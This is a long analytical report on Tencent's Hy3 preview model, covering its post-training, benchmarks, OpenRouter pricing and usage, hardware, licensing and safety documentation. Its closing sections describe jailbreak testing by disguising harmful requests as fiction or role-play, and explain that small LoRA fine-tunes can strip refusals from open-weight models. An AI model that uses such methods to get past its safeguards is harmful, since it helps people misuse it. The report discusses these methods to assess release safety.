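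The standard formula has two side effects that later variants are meant to remove. First, it divides by the attempt's length, so each token in a failed attempt of 20,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 2,000. A model can therefore learn to write longer answers when it is failing. DAPO instead weights all tokens in the group equally. Second, the formula divides by the standard deviation, which makes rare results count for more. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists another variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops this division.

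### Whether Tencent trained Hy3 preview this way

Tencent supports GRPO for further training of the full Hy3. On that model's card, it points users to verl, an open-source program for reinforcement learning. This does not confirm that Tencent trained Hy3 preview with GRPO.

The guess is reasonable, though. Sheng lists GRPO and PPO together among the methods the in-house system supports. The slides also name DataProto, verl's format for passing data between programs, so Tencent's system is probably related to verl. But Sheng also lists on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and a stronger model scores each token. Tencent may have combined several of these, as DeepSeek did for R1.

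The rebuilt infrastructure could have brought gains even with an unchanged algorithm, because attempts at agent tasks vary widely in length. Suppose seven of eight attempts take five minutes and the last takes an hour. If each runs on its own chips and the next update has to wait for all of them, the chips are idle 80 per cent of the time. Sheng describes two remedies. Partial rollout pauses unfinished attempts and resumes them later. Asynchronous training updates the model while other attempts are still running. Some attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model, which the ratio $\rho$ partly corrects for. With less idle time, the same chips can run more training attempts.

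Even so, reinforcement learning on a model this large takes a lot of hardware. verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* gives an example that runs on 512 H20 chips with 96 gigabytes each, or about 49 terabytes of memory. Hy3 preview has less than half as many parameters, but few outside groups could repeat this kind of training on it.

### The three reasoning settings

Developers choose how much Hy3 preview reasons by setting `reasoning_effort` to `no_think` (the default), `low` or `high`. All three settings use the same parameters. The software adds the chosen setting to the model's input, and the model learned to respond to it during training.

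Reasoning helps because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it answers a hard question directly, it has very few passes through the network to work out the answer. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes and lets it refer back to earlier results.

Reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. In the Artificial Analysis scores that Design for Online copied, apparently from runs in direct mode, Hy3 preview got 67.5 per cent on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, and 33.7 on AA-LCR, the test of long documents. With reasoning, it scored 92.7 and 54.7. On Terminal-Bench Hard, reasoning raised the score only from 31.8 to 34.1, or about one task in 44. This may be because the terminal shows errors as the agent works, so the model can correct itself step by step even in direct mode.

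Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen reasoning. If the reward depends only on the final result, extra tokens carry no penalty and sometimes turn a failure into a success. That would fit Hy3 preview's unusually high token use on the Intelligence Index. Tencent's developers had the same problem with Hy4, and in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November they called "overthinking" the hardest behavior to fix in post-training, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). For the smaller Hy4 flash, they used reinforcement learning to keep the reasoning shorter.

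The full Hy3 kept all three settings. Willison found from Hy4 preview's template that the model accepts only `high` and `no_think`. The default is now `high`.

### What the base model shows about pre-training

The best evidence of the effect of pre-training comes from Hy3 preview-Base. The model card compares it with three other base models on 20 benchmarks. It scores highest on eight, including all three mathematics tests, both multilingual tests and two of the four programming tests.

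Its largest leads are five points on MATH and four on LiveCodeBench, both over Kimi K2. On CRUXEval-I, where a model has to work out what input makes a program produce a given output, it leads GLM-4.5 by nearly three points. It does not lead on MMLU or SimpleQA, which test general knowledge, though less than a point separates the four models on MMLU.

The pre-training was good, especially for a model of this size, and it was strongest in areas that matter for coding agents. A model that already writes sound programs succeeds more often in its first attempts at a task, and reinforcement learning depends on some attempts succeeding.

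The table doesn't show how much of the improvement over Hy2 this explains. It compares Hy3 preview-Base with three older rival models and omits Hy2's own base model, so Hy3 preview-Base may be far better than Hy2's base or only slightly better. Tencent could find out by giving Hy2's base model the new post-training and comparing the result with Hy3 preview. Outsiders cannot run that experiment because they have neither Hy2's base model nor the post-training data.

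These benchmarks are also a poor guide to agent work. Completing a short program after seeing one example doesn't show that a base model can explore a large project, run tests and recover from a mistake. The two stages also overlap, because developers often add worked solutions and other instruction-like text late in pre-training. A high score on MATH may partly reflect such text.

### What more post-training added in the full Hy3

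Comparing the full Hy3 with the preview comes closer to a controlled experiment, because both run on the same model code, as vLLM confirms. Tencent attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning and better, more varied post-training data, informed by feedback from over 50 products.

The table compares Tencent's scores. The margins use the same formula as the earlier comparison with Hy2. That formula treats the two models as if they had faced different tasks.

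| | Hy3 preview | Full Hy3 | Gain (points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.4 | 78.0 | 3.6 | ±5.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 46.0 | 57.9 | 11.9 | ±5.1 |
| BrowseComp | 67.1 | 84.2 | 17.1 | ±3.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the full Hy3 solved 18 more tasks than the preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But that benchmark leaves little room for improvement. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty were all impossible, the preview failed only 46 solvable tasks and the full Hy3 failed 28. SWE-bench Pro is harder and less contaminated, and the gain there is much larger.

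The 17-point gain on BrowseComp is the largest and the easiest to inflate. If Tencent cleared old search results from the context only when testing the full Hy3, that could account for most of the gain, judging by how much it helped GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

Tencent also reports results from internal tests that resemble everyday use:

- The hallucination rate, meaning how often the model makes things up, fell from 12.5 to 5.4 per cent.
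- The rate of common-sense errors fell from 25.4 to 12.7 per cent.
- The rate of problems in conversations with several turns fell from 17.4 to 7.9 per cent.

All three rates fell by half or slightly more. Tencent credits cleaner data and training constraints for the first two, and combined work on examples and reinforcement learning for the third. These are the kinds of flaw that Yao said a preview is meant to expose. He said in June that benchmark questions are long and precise, whereas real users type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions.

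But nobody outside Tencent can check the figures, and the company does not describe the questions or say what it counts as a hallucination. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often. Tencent trained the model to admit when evidence is missing, which is good behavior, but the rate means little without the share of questions the model still answers correctly.

In a blind test, 270 experts rated the full Hy3 and GLM-5.1 on tasks from their own work. The full Hy3 averaged 2.67 out of 4 and GLM-5.1 averaged 2.51. Hy3's lead was largest in building web interfaces, in data and storage, and in CI/CD, the automatic testing and release of software. Tencent does not report the number of tasks or the spread of the ratings. If each expert rated one task, and the difference between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error would be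 about 0.14, only slightly less than the lead of 0.16. The test did not include the preview, so it does not show how much the full Hy3 improved on it.

The scores are good evidence that post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its size. They make it likely that post-training also produced much of the earlier improvement over Hy2, which was largest in the same kind of work.

The effects of the individual post-training changes cannot be separated, because Tencent simultaneously increased the amount of reinforcement learning, improved the data and fixed faults that users had reported. It also repaired unreliable tool calls. An agent that identifies a bug but sends a badly formed command fails the task, so part of the gain may come from better reliability rather than better programming.

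Further large-scale pre-training between the preview and the full Hy3 is unlikely, because Tencent describes only post-training and did not release a new base model with the full version. The unchanged architecture alone does not prove that both versions started from the same base model, since Tencent could have continued pre-training without altering the model's dimensions.

### Hy4

Tencent also scaled up pre-training for its next generation, Hy4 preview, which has 770 billion total and 49 billion active parameters. It scores 92.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 87.2 for Hy3 preview, so it answers about ten more of the 198 questions correctly and makes 40 per cent fewer mistakes.

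In another blind test, 163 Tencent experts compared Hy4 preview's work on 203 engineering tasks with that of two Chinese rivals, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Tencent reports that Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3. Tencent's percentages work out to 95 wins and 82 losses against GLM-5.3, and 104 wins and 83 losses against Kimi K3, with the rest tied. If two models were equally good, a gap between wins and losses at least as large as the one with GLM-5.3 would appear more than a third of the time, and one at least as large as that with Kimi K3 about one time in seven. The test therefore shows that Hy4 preview was close to these rivals, but not that it was better.

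Tencent says Hy4 preview also helped develop itself: it proposed changes to training methods, data and evaluation, ran the experiments and used the results to plan the next ones. Tencent doesn't report how much this improved the model, so outsiders can't separate this effect from those of size and data either.

TechNode reported that the finished Hy4, launched in November, has the same language backbone as its preview but can also interpret images and video. Tencent again reports a lower hallucination rate than in the preview, down from 12.95 to 7.2 per cent. Both rates are higher than the 5.4 per cent it gave for the full Hy3, but this doesn't show that the larger model hallucinates more. The tests probably differ, since Tencent ties the Hy4 figures to its work on search.

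In a blind test, 213 professionals judged results from 579 financial tasks. Hy4 averaged 3.04, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 2.97 and well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, both at 2.68. Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of financial tasks, so the result may not extend to other fields.

In the Reddit session, the team said that Hy4 could still improve significantly, especially in post-training, and that Tencent was investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning. The team also expects the next generation to have far more parameters.

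## What it costs to use, and why it led OpenRouter's rankings

In early May 2026, Hy3 preview processed more tokens on OpenRouter than any other model. A two-week free offer put it in first place, and a low price afterwards helped keep it near the top until mid-June. It is less clear who was using it, and OpenRouter's public figures don't rule out that a few businesses running automated jobs produced most of the traffic.

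### Tencent's prices and the discount on OpenRouter

Tencent launched Hy3 preview on TokenHub at about $0.18 per million tokens of input, the text sent to the model, and $0.59 per million tokens of output, the text it generates. Cached input, which the service had already processed for an earlier request, cost about $0.06 per million tokens. Tencent also sold monthly plans for use with agent software such as OpenClaw, starting at about $4.10.

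These were starting prices, which apply only to requests of up to 16,000 input tokens. Tencent's prices, listed in yuan, rise with the length of the request. Above 32,000 input tokens, input costs two-thirds more than the starting price and output costs twice as much, or about $0.30 and $1.18 per million tokens. An agent soon passes 32,000 tokens when it reads a few long source files.

When the free offer ended, OpenRouter listed the model at $0.066 for input, 63 per cent below Tencent's starting price, and $0.26 for output, 56 per cent below. These prices match those of SiliconFlow, a Singapore-based company that was the only one serving the model on OpenRouter.

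| Dollars per million tokens | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHub at launch, short requests | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| OpenRouter, May | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| OpenRouter, 8 June | 0.063 | – | 0.21 |
| OpenRouter, November | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The discount did not last. By November another company, GMICloud, was the only provider on OpenRouter, at almost exactly Tencent's launch prices.

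Hy3 preview had only one provider, which is unusual for an open-weight model. Thirteen companies served DeepSeek V4 Flash, Hy3 preview's main rival on price, through OpenRouter in May. Hy3 preview's restrictive licence may have deterred other providers. ModelIndex.ai's *Hy3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists six providers for the full Hy3, which has a less restrictive licence.

### Why agents mostly pay for input

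A language model does not retain earlier requests, so the software has to resend the whole conversation each time, including the instructions, any files the agent has read and the model's earlier replies. This costs almost nothing in a short chat, but an agent may send a new request after every command it runs.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, and a tool returns another 1,000. The first request contains 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. The total input over 50 steps is

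$$50\times10{,}000+2{,}000\times\frac{50\times49}{2}=2{,}950{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

The model writes only 50,000 tokens in that time, so input makes up 98 per cent of the total. Because each request is longer than the one before, doubling the job to 100 steps nearly quadruples the input, to 10.9 million tokens.

The longest workflow Tencent reported had 495 steps. Over that many steps, an agent that started from the same 10,000 tokens could add only about 500 tokens per step before it filled the context window, unless its software shortened the history along the way. At that rate, it would send about 66 million input tokens in total, which would cost $4.36 without caching at $0.066 per million.

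Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work. The provider keeps the key-value cache between requests, so the model processes only the new text. The new request must begin with exactly the same text as the old one. If the software changes a line near the beginning, the provider has to process everything after it again.

In the 50-step example, 108,000 input tokens are new and the other 2.84 million are repeats. If every repeated token were cached, the input would cost about 9 cents at SiliconFlow's prices instead of 19. Output adds 1.3 cents either way.

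### What customers paid after caching

OpenRouter publishes an effective price for each model, which is the average its customers pay for input once caching is taken into account. If $p$ is the price of fresh input, $c$ the price of cached input and $h$ the cached share, then

$$\text{effective price}=(1-h)\,p+h\,c$$

In late May, Hy3 preview's effective price was $0.034. SiliconFlow charged $0.066 for fresh input and 44 per cent of that, or $0.029, for cached input. The cached share was therefore

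$$h=\frac{0.066-0.034}{0.066-0.029}\approx0.86$$

About 86 per cent of the input came from a cache. The formula also matches OpenRouter's November figures. With 44.2 per cent of input cached, and prices of $0.18 for uncached input and $0.06 for cached input, it gives $0.127, the effective price on the page. By then, customers were paying nearly four times as much for input as in May, because the list price had risen and they were reusing less text.

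DeepSeek V4 Flash was even cheaper when DeepSeek ran it, with an effective price of $0.018. Its fresh input cost about $0.14, twice as much as Hy3 preview's, but its cached input cost only 2 per cent of that, or $0.0028. By the same formula, about 89 per cent of its input was cached, hardly more than for Hy3 preview, so its lower effective price came almost entirely from the bigger discount on cached input.

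Hy3 preview was therefore cheaper when less than about 74 per cent of the input was cached, and DeepSeek was cheaper above that. For the 50-step agent with perfect caching, the input would have cost 9 cents with Hy3 preview and 2.3 cents with DeepSeek.

Some customers could not or would not use DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek is based in China and, according to its OpenRouter entry, could train on their prompts. The other companies serving V4 Flash charged 20 to 50 per cent of the full price for cached input. At a typical full price of $0.10, with 86 per cent of the input cached, their effective prices would have been $0.031 to $0.057. For these customers, Hy3 preview was among the cheapest capable models.

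Tencent has since discounted cached input much more heavily. Hy4 flash, a small model it released in November, costs 0.5 yuan per million tokens of fresh input and 0.02 yuan per million cached tokens, which is 4 per cent of the fresh price (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*).

### From first place to fourth

In the last week of the free offer, Hy3 preview processed 3.66 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, about four times as many as the week before. It also ranked first for coding and tool use, according to the Tencent post reproduced in traeai's *腾讯Hy在X:发布两周后,Hy3预览版成为OpenRouter周排行榜第一名*.

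Use fell after customers had to start paying on 8 May, then mostly recovered. On 13 May OpenRouter showed 1.69 trillion tokens for the paid version, which had been available for only five or six days. That implies daily use had dropped by between a third and a half. By 27 May the weekly figure had risen to 3.06 trillion, or 84 per cent of the last free week.

News reports made the recovery look larger than it was. The Chinese business newspaper *National Business Daily* reported that use had risen 210 per cent in the week of 11 to 17 May, putting the model back in first place. But OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions separately, and the paid one had existed for only three days of the previous week. Even if daily use had stayed the same, the four extra days would have raised the weekly total by 133 per cent.

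| Week | Model | Tokens (trillions) | Share of OpenRouter's total (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last free week, early May | Hy3 preview (free) | 3.66 | 15.4 | 1 |
| 1–7 June | Hy3 preview | 2.94 | 8.1 | 2 |
| 15–21 June | Hy3 preview | 3.63 | 7.8 | 4 |
| 6–12 July | Full Hy3 (free) | 6.13 | 11.2 | 1 |
| Week to 6 September | Full Hy3 | 3.99 | 3.5 | 7 |

The first share is Tencent's own figure, and the others are calculated from the published totals. DeepSeek V4 Flash took the lead in the second half of May, and Hy3 preview stayed second for three weeks (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席*). Hy3 preview's usage peaked at about 4.1 trillion tokens in the week of 8 to 14 June. The next week it dropped out of the top three for the first time in nearly two months (宋, 2026, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*).

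Hy3 preview processed 3.63 trillion tokens that week, almost exactly as many as when it ranked first in early May. But OpenRouter's total traffic had roughly doubled since then, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and MiniMax M3 had overtaken it. By early July, it ranked eighth or ninth.

The full Hy3 then went through much the same cycle. It was free on OpenRouter until 21 July (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). It ranked first in its first week (宋, 2026, *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上*) and again in its second (东方财富网, 2026, *调用量连续八周增长！中国大模型单周包揽全球前五 腾讯Hy3 (free)蝉联第一*). By early September, it was seventh, and Tencent's new Hy4 preview was first (OpenRouter, 2026, *LLM Rankings*).

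### Who was using it in May

The ranking puzzled people outside China because hardly any of them were talking about the model. On 25 May it was processing over 50 per cent more tokens than Claude, though it was clearly weaker than the best Claude models. Input made up 98 per cent of the traffic. The five public apps that used the model most accounted for less than 1 per cent of its activity. SiliconFlow had handled relatively little traffic on OpenRouter before it began serving Hy3 preview.

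Price partly explains why Hy3 preview led the rankings. American companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models, which have made up at least 30 per cent of their tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025, 宋 reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, attributes these models' appeal to the rising cost of using AI. But price doesn't explain why customers chose this cheap model over others. By early July, Hy3 preview's effective price had fallen to about the level of DeepSeek's, yet it ranked lower than ever. Having a single provider may have contributed to the decline, since at least one user gave up on the model after repeatedly hitting request limits.

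The free offer explains the sudden rise better than the price does. A developer who has built a model into an automated process during a free trial has little reason to remove it if the bill is small. The recovery after 8 May fits this explanation, as does the case of Ox Alpha, an anonymous free model that topped the ranking in late summer. Zhipu AI revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and ended the free test. The paid version then doubled its weekly tokens to 12.4 trillion and rose to third, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手*.

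A data scientist who examined OpenRouter's figures in May guessed that one large app, unconnected with Tencent, was using Hy3 preview to process data. The publicly listed apps accounted for only about 1 per cent of the model's use, which is consistent with this guess but is weak evidence for it. OpenRouter lists only apps that agree to tracking, so the other 99 per cent could have come from one private customer or from thousands of developers using their own software.

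The mix of tokens doesn't show whether the traffic came from coding agents or bulk processing either, because both can produce a lot of cached input and little output. For example, a company might send the same 8,600 tokens of instructions with each 1,400-token document and get a 200-token answer. Then 86 per cent of the input would be cached and 98 per cent of all tokens would be input, as in OpenRouter's figures. At 3.06 trillion tokens a week, that would be 300 million documents, or about 500 per second. The same traffic could also have come from about a million of the 50-step agent jobs described above.

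A small number of customers could have produced all of Hy3 preview's traffic. A solo developer reported that a small app of theirs used almost two billion tokens a day, and about 220 customers using that much would have accounted for the total.

The whole week's use was also surprisingly cheap. At the effective price of $0.034 for input and $0.26 for output, 3.06 trillion tokens cost

$$3{,}060{,}000\times(0.98\times0.034+0.02\times0.26)\approx\$118{,}000$$

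That is about $6 million a year, which a single medium-sized software company could afford. A company could also afford to spend that much on a high place in the ranking as advertising. Tencent had a motive, since it used the ranking to promote the model. ciw.news' *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent’s AI architecture starts to deliver* reports that Tencent's first-quarter results cited 7.7 trillion OpenRouter tokens since 28 April, a count that includes free use. SiliconFlow may also have sold the model at a loss to attract customers. But there is no direct evidence that anyone bought or faked traffic, and the free offer was a legitimate promotion that could have achieved the same high ranking.

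### What OpenRouter's ranking measures

OpenRouter adds up the input and output tokens that each version of a model processes, excluding requests that customers keep private. Cached input counts in full even though it costs less. In the 50-step example, the agent's starting 10,000 tokens add 500,000 to the model's total because the software sends them 50 times. The ranking therefore favours models that people use for long automated jobs.

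OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that the ranking measures adoption, not quality, and that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending. Token counts for the same task vary because some models write more than others and each model's tokenizer splits text differently. Hy3 preview was unusually wordy in Artificial Analysis' tests, and an agent has to send a model's replies back to it at every later step, so long replies add to the count repeatedly. The figures also leave out what customers buy directly from a model's developer. This makes comparisons with Claude especially unreliable, because Anthropic sells access itself and a business that uses only Claude has little need for a marketplace.

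In an online discussion of the puzzle in May, a co-founder of OpenRouter agreed that the company should give some indication of how many customers are behind a model's traffic. Speaking generally and not about Hy3 preview, the co-founder said that a very large app often accounts for a lot of volume but almost always has many users of its own. This leaves open whether to count the apps or their users. If a coding app with a million users changes its default model, a million people start using the new one, but only the app's developers have chosen it.

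OpenRouter does not appear to have identified Hy3 preview's customers since then. By September it was also ranking the leading models for each type of task by their share of customers' spending. Spending share is a better measure of what customers are willing to pay for, because a model can't rank higher just by being so cheap that customers use it wastefully, but it still doesn't show how many customers a model has.

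### Tencent's own figures for speed and use

Tencent says Hy3 preview cut the wait for the first token by 54 per cent in its coding and office agents. This wait matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent waits again at every step. In November, OpenRouter measured a wait of 2.05 seconds and a writing speed of 106 tokens per second. At those speeds, the 50-step job would take just under ten minutes, excluding the time the tools need, with less than two minutes spent waiting for first tokens. The measurements come from GMICloud's servers, so they don't test Tencent's claim about its own products.

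Tencent has also published several figures for the growth in use, each with a different starting point:

- **7 May:** Hy3 preview was processing ten times as many tokens as Hy2 had, and over 16.5 times as many in coding and agent products, as Zhitong Finance's *Tencent Mix Yuan* (2026) reported.
- **6 July:** Tencent announced that the model's average daily tokens had risen twentyfold since its launch. The number of WorkBuddy users who actively chose it had grown sixfold.
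- **15 July:** Total use of the full Hy3 was more than 68 times that of Hy2, according to 第一财经's *上线一周，腾讯混元Hy3总调用量增长超68倍* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent Plans Larger Hy4 Model After Hy3 Usage Jumps 68-Fold* (2026) describes the same increase as one in weekly use.

The twentyfold rise is hard to interpret because Tencent gives no absolute numbers. Use of a new model is low in its first days, while customers are still on the old one, so almost any successful launch produces a large multiple. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter rose only about four and a half times between the end of April and the peak in June, so most of the twentyfold rise must have come from the first few days or from Tencent's own services, where the company decides which model many users get.

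A shift from chat to agents can also multiply token use without adding any users. The 50-step job uses three million tokens, as many as 1,500 chats of 2,000 tokens each. The WorkBuddy figure is more informative because it counts people rather than tokens, and only those who chose the model themselves. But Tencent has not said how many users there were, and a sixfold rise could be from 1,000 to 6,000 or from one million to six million.

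## Running the weights, the licence and the safety documentation

Anyone with enough hardware can download Hy3 preview and run it without paying for tokens. The hardware is expensive, though, and Tencent's licence kept the model out of the European Union. Tencent also published very little about the model's safety when it released the weights.

### The memory it needs

Hy3 preview's weights, including those of the layer that drafts tokens ahead, take up 598 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Tencent recommends a server with eight GPUs and suggests Nvidia's H20-3e or another type with a lot of memory. The H20-3e has 141 gigabytes, compared with 96 for the ordinary H20.

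Tencent's launch commands split the matrices in every layer among the eight GPUs, and each GPU gets one of the model's eight sets of keys and values. The GPUs have to combine their partial results in every layer, so they need very fast connections. Eight separate computers on an office network would be far slower.

The memory left after loading the weights can hold the key-value cache. A single conversation that fills the context window needs about 86 gigabytes (80 GiB) of cache.

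| Server | Total memory (GB) | Left with 16-bit weights (GB) | Left with 8-bit weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs with 80 GB each | 640 | 42 | 340 |
| 8 GPUs with 96 GB each | 768 | 170 | 468 |
| 8 GPUs with 141 GB each | 1,128 | 530 | 828 |
| 4 GPUs with 141 GB each | 564 | does not fit | 264 |

Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, a common setup, can load the 16-bit weights but don't have enough memory left for even one full-length conversation. The server Tencent recommends has room for about six at once, or slightly fewer in practice because the software also needs memory.

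Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the model's size. Tencent published the full Hy3 in both 16 bits and an 8-bit format called FP8, and Willison puts the 8-bit version at 300 gigabytes. Tencent released the preview only in 16 bits and referred users to AngelSlim, its toolkit for compressing models. An 8-bit copy of the preview would be the same size as the full Hy3's, so it would fit on four H20-3e chips. It would also usually generate text faster, since the chips would fetch about 20 gigabytes of active parameters for each token instead of 40.

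Compression makes the weights less precise. In the most common 8-bit format for weights, rounding can change a number by up to about 6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in the 16-bit format. The errors go in both directions and partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products, so 8-bit models usually score close to the originals. Small differences can still build up over a long agent task, so it makes sense to test a compressed copy on the actual work first.

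Most users would not have saved money by running the model themselves. If an eight-GPU server rented for $16 an hour, an hour's rent would have bought 89 million tokens of fresh input at Tencent's launch price for short requests. Renting a server therefore made sense mainly for organizations that could keep it busy all day or could not send their data to another company.

### Fine-tuning

Tencent supplied scripts and a guide for training Hy3 preview further. They support full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

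Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the model. With the usual training method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For 295 billion parameters, that comes to 4.7 terabytes, which requires at least 34 H20-3e chips before counting the training text. Tencent included settings for DeepSpeed ZeRO, software that divides this data among many GPUs.

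LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices, and only these change during training. The query matrix in each layer has 4,096 × 8,192 entries, or 33.6 million. If the narrow matrices have a width of 16, they have 16 × (4,096 + 8,192) entries, or about 197,000. Adding such pairs to all the attention matrices in the model means training only 45 million parameters. The original weights still have to be in memory, so LoRA needs roughly the same server as running the model, but no more than that.

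### Who could use Hy3 preview

Tencent's own licence for Hy3 preview is called the Tencent Hy Community License Agreement. Dataconomy describes the licence as allowing commercial use, but there are conditions. *You open-sourced my ass*, an angry post on Hugging Face, quotes several from the licence of the same name that Tencent had attached to Hy-MT2, a translation model. Tencent sometimes adapts its licences to a particular model, so the wording for Hy3 preview may differ, but the main terms are probably the same:

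- A company whose products have more than 100 million monthly users needs separate permission, which Tencent can refuse.
- Nobody may use the model to improve any other AI model, except Tencent's own Hy models and versions derived from them.
- Courts in Hong Kong have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.
- Anyone who passes the model on must include a notice with set wording. Tencent also encourages users to write a blog post about the model and to label their products "Powered by Tencent HY", but doesn't require either.

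The user threshold affects very few companies, but they include Tencent's main rivals, ByteDance and Alibaba, whose chatbots are both above it. In Tencent's earlier Hunyuan licences, the threshold applies to the number of users in the month before the model's release, so a company that grew past it later would keep its rights. The post is therefore probably wrong to argue that the clause punishes success by taking rights away from small companies as they grow.

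The ban on improving other models affects far more people. Developers often use a strong model to write examples for training a smaller one, or to grade the smaller model's answers during reinforcement learning. Under the post's interpretation, the ban covers the model's output, which would rule out both uses. A developer could still fine-tune Hy3 preview-Base, because the result would be a version of Tencent's own model.

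The licence also depended on where the user was. In a discussion on Tencent's Hugging Face page for the full Hy3, a user in the EU thanked the company for "removing the EU license blocks", and another described the old terms as a complete ban on use there. The ban probably also covered the United Kingdom and South Korea, because Tencent (2025) excluded all three territories in the licence for its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0.

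Regulation is a plausible reason for the exclusions. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Regulation explains the UK's exclusion less well, since the country had no general AI law when Tencent wrote the 2025 licence. The restrictions made the model awkward to offer for hosting companies with customers around the world, which may be why only one served it on OpenRouter.

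### Apache 2.0 and the term "open source"

Tencent released the full Hy3 under the Apache License 2.0, a widely used software licence. It has no limits on country, company size or purpose, so users may sell products built on the model and train other models with its output. Anyone who redistributes the model has to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files they changed. The licence also lets users use contributors' patents that cover the model, but they lose that right if they sue anyone for patent infringement over it.

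Tencent describes the new licence as "commercially permissive", and works with the South Korean company Cafe24 to offer the full Hy3 in that country. It also moved Hy-MT2 to Apache 2.0, according to a reply to the post that had criticised that model's licence.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires that a licence not discriminate against any group of people or field of use. A licence that excludes whole countries and the largest companies discriminates against groups of people, and one that forbids improving other AI models discriminates against a field of use. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classes the HunyuanImage licence as "source-available", meaning that people can get the files but not use them freely. The angry post is therefore wrong to accept that Tencent's licence meets the definition because the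 source code is available.

Apache 2.0 passes both tests, so the full Hy3's licence is open source. It is less clear that the model itself is, because the Open Source Initiative's separate 2024 definition for AI also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Tencent has published far less than that about either version, so "open-weight" is still the more accurate term for both.

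There is now little reason to choose the preview over the full Hy3, which needs the same hardware, scores higher and, under its new licence, has fewer legal restrictions.

### Safety information for Hy3 preview

Hy3 preview's model card reports results in mathematics, science, coding and agent work, but no safety tests. The release-day README in Tencent's code repository has the same contents. Neither document states which requests the model should refuse, how often it refuses them, or whether anyone tested its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

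Tencent probably checked the model's responses before using it in Yuanbao, because China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. But such an assessment largely covers what a chatbot says to ordinary users, including on political subjects, and might not show what a skilled attacker could do with the weights.

The card for the full Hy3 gives error rates, which concern reliability, but no results for misuse either.

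The safety score on suyoumo's OpenClaw leaderboard comes from an assistant's everyday tasks, so it is a poor substitute for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In such a test, researchers make harmful requests directly, then disguise them, for example as fiction or a long role-play, and count how often the model gives real help. For an open-weight model, they should also repeat the test after fine-tuning the model to comply, because an attacker can do the same.

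Hy3 preview probably added little danger, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were about as good at coding and people could already download both. Its result on the high-school biology olympiad shows good textbook knowledge, but guiding someone through laboratory work takes much more than that. These are inferences from general ability, though, and Tencent could have given much better evidence by publishing tests of the dangerous skills themselves.

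### Why Tencent cannot recall the weights

A company that offers a model only through an API controls every copy of it. It can screen requests and answers, block abusive customers, retrain the model when someone finds a new jailbreak, or withdraw it. With Hy3 preview, Tencent has this control only over its own services. Hugging Face counted 60,712 downloads of the model in a single month. Some of those were automated or repeated, but even a few hundred copies would keep the model in circulation, because their owners could still run and share them if Tencent deleted it from every site.

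People who run their own copy can leave out any external filter, because filters are separate programs. They can also weaken the refusals the model learned in post-training. In many open models, fine-tuning on a small set of examples of compliance with harmful requests removes most refusals, and LoRA makes this affordable for anyone who can run the model. Hy3 preview-Base has few refusals to remove. The licence offers little protection, since the threat of legal action in Hong Kong is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

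A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work on an open-weight model before release. Safeguards that limit what the model knows, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, are the most likely to last. A few examples can be enough to train a model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it a missing skill takes expertise, data and computing power.

### What Tencent did differently with Hy4

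Tencent filtered material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of Hy4's training data, and limited the model's security training to defensive work, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system, and penetration testing is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Moonshot AI had restricted its newest model in a similar way a month earlier.

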